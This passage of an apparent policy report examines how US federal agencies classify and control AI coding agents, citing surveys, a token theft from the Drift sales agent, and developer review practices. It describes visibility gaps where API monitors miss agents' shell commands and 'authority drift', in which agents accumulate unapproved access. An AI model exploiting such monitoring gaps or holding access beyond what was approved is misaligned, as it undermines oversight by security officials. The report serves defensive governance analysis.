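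The 24% figure is for high or complete visibility into AI's use of APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. A coding agent also does much of its work by running shell commands on one machine. A tool that monitors API traffic may not detect those commands, so visibility into coding agents could well be lower.

Kovalsky also describes "authority drift", in which an agent gradually gains more access than anyone approved. It may inherit the access of a system it connects to, or a developer may add a tool to solve an urgent problem. Broad access is also quicker to set up, and nobody narrows it later. In the article's main example, attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales agent, in August 2025 and used them to take data from more than 700 organizations. Netskope sells products for this problem, but an ISSO can easily test the claim by comparing an agent's current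 permissions with those in the signed security plan.

The other two federal surveys measure adoption. According to ExecutiveBiz, 58% of the agencies represented in Booz Allen's survey had deployed or were piloting agents, but 28% of respondents were highly confident in their agency's ability to field them. Booz Allen's *AI is Now the Central Challenge of Federal Cybersecurity* (2026) also reports that 79% were extremely or very concerned about adversaries using AI to speed up attacks. MeriTalk found that 45% of its respondents were already using agents and another 34% were exploring or piloting them. Each survey had about 100 respondents, so sampling error alone could move many of these figures by nine or ten points. The surveys also count help desk assistants as agents, along with coding agents.

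For an accreditor, the most worrying federal figure is the 22% whose organizations haven't settled who is accountable for an incident caused by an agent. Every version of the grants portal's security plan named someone accountable. If a plan names no one, the AO who signs it accepts a risk that nobody below them has agreed to manage.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* comes closest to describing how agents run. It reports that most agents have no distinct identity and inherit existing permissions. The Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) gives the figure as 68%. The respondents aren't specifically federal, and Aembit sells identities for software. But these findings match NIST's description of agents that work in a developer's own session, and federal developers use many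 of the same products.

### What practitioners describe

At the Naval Surface Warfare Center's Dahlgren Division, which works on weapons, developers use OpenAI models in an internal Azure environment. Leroy Mrozowski, who leads the division's software modernization, says in GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* that the environment has guardrails and keeps data off the open internet. Developers have the final say on every AI recommendation, and teams reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it reaches production.

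Dahlgren's arrangement follows the untrusted-software approach in both confining the AI and checking its code. The 70% is harder to interpret. If it includes autocomplete suggestions that developers typed past, we can learn little from it about security review. If it counts finished changes, either the reviewers are much stricter than the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, or the AI was producing poor code. Whatever the figure counts, Mrozowski describes developers who choose what to accept, which is closer to the playbook's lower levels than to an agent working alone overnight.

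Two civilian officials disagreed about keeping a human in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department set conditions that would suit a coding agent treated as untrusted software. Ajay Phogat's position is compatible with any of the three models.

Working groups offer a broader but less specific view. ATARC, a nonprofit that brings together technologists from government and industry, published two relevant papers in 2026. *The New Logic of Innovation* proposes treating agents as non-person entities under zero trust. *Operationalizing Zero Trust for AI Systems* reports, without measuring the trend, that agencies increasingly authenticate, monitor and validate AI "like any other critical enterprise asset". It also mentions least privilege and separate network segments for AI. Both papers combine the controls of an account with those of a program.

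### The usual classification

The most common classification in this evidence is as a software component with the access of a service account. Defense officials authorize the tool as software and treat its code as unverified. For the agent's permissions, the department's advisers borrow from how agencies manage accounts. The insider model provides much of the vocabulary, such as "team member" and "junior developer", and the idea of gradually expanding an agent's freedom, but hardly any of the requirements.

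Agents on developers' machines may not fit this description. If federal agencies resemble the organizations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, many coding agents act as the developer who started them. The security plan might list the product in its software inventory without describing its access, because the agent formally has none of its own. In such cases nobody has decided how to classify the agent, and it has the developer's privileges by default.

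The finding also relies heavily on one department, whose binding instruction is only three months old. Civilian agencies, which have different data and fewer in-house software teams, may do things differently. The surveys' published results don't show which controls an ISSO applied to an agent, and officials who talk to reporters probably run better programs than most. An inspector general could get a much firmer answer by reviewing a few dozen authorization packages for development platforms and noting whether each coding agent appears in the software inventory, the account register, both or neither.
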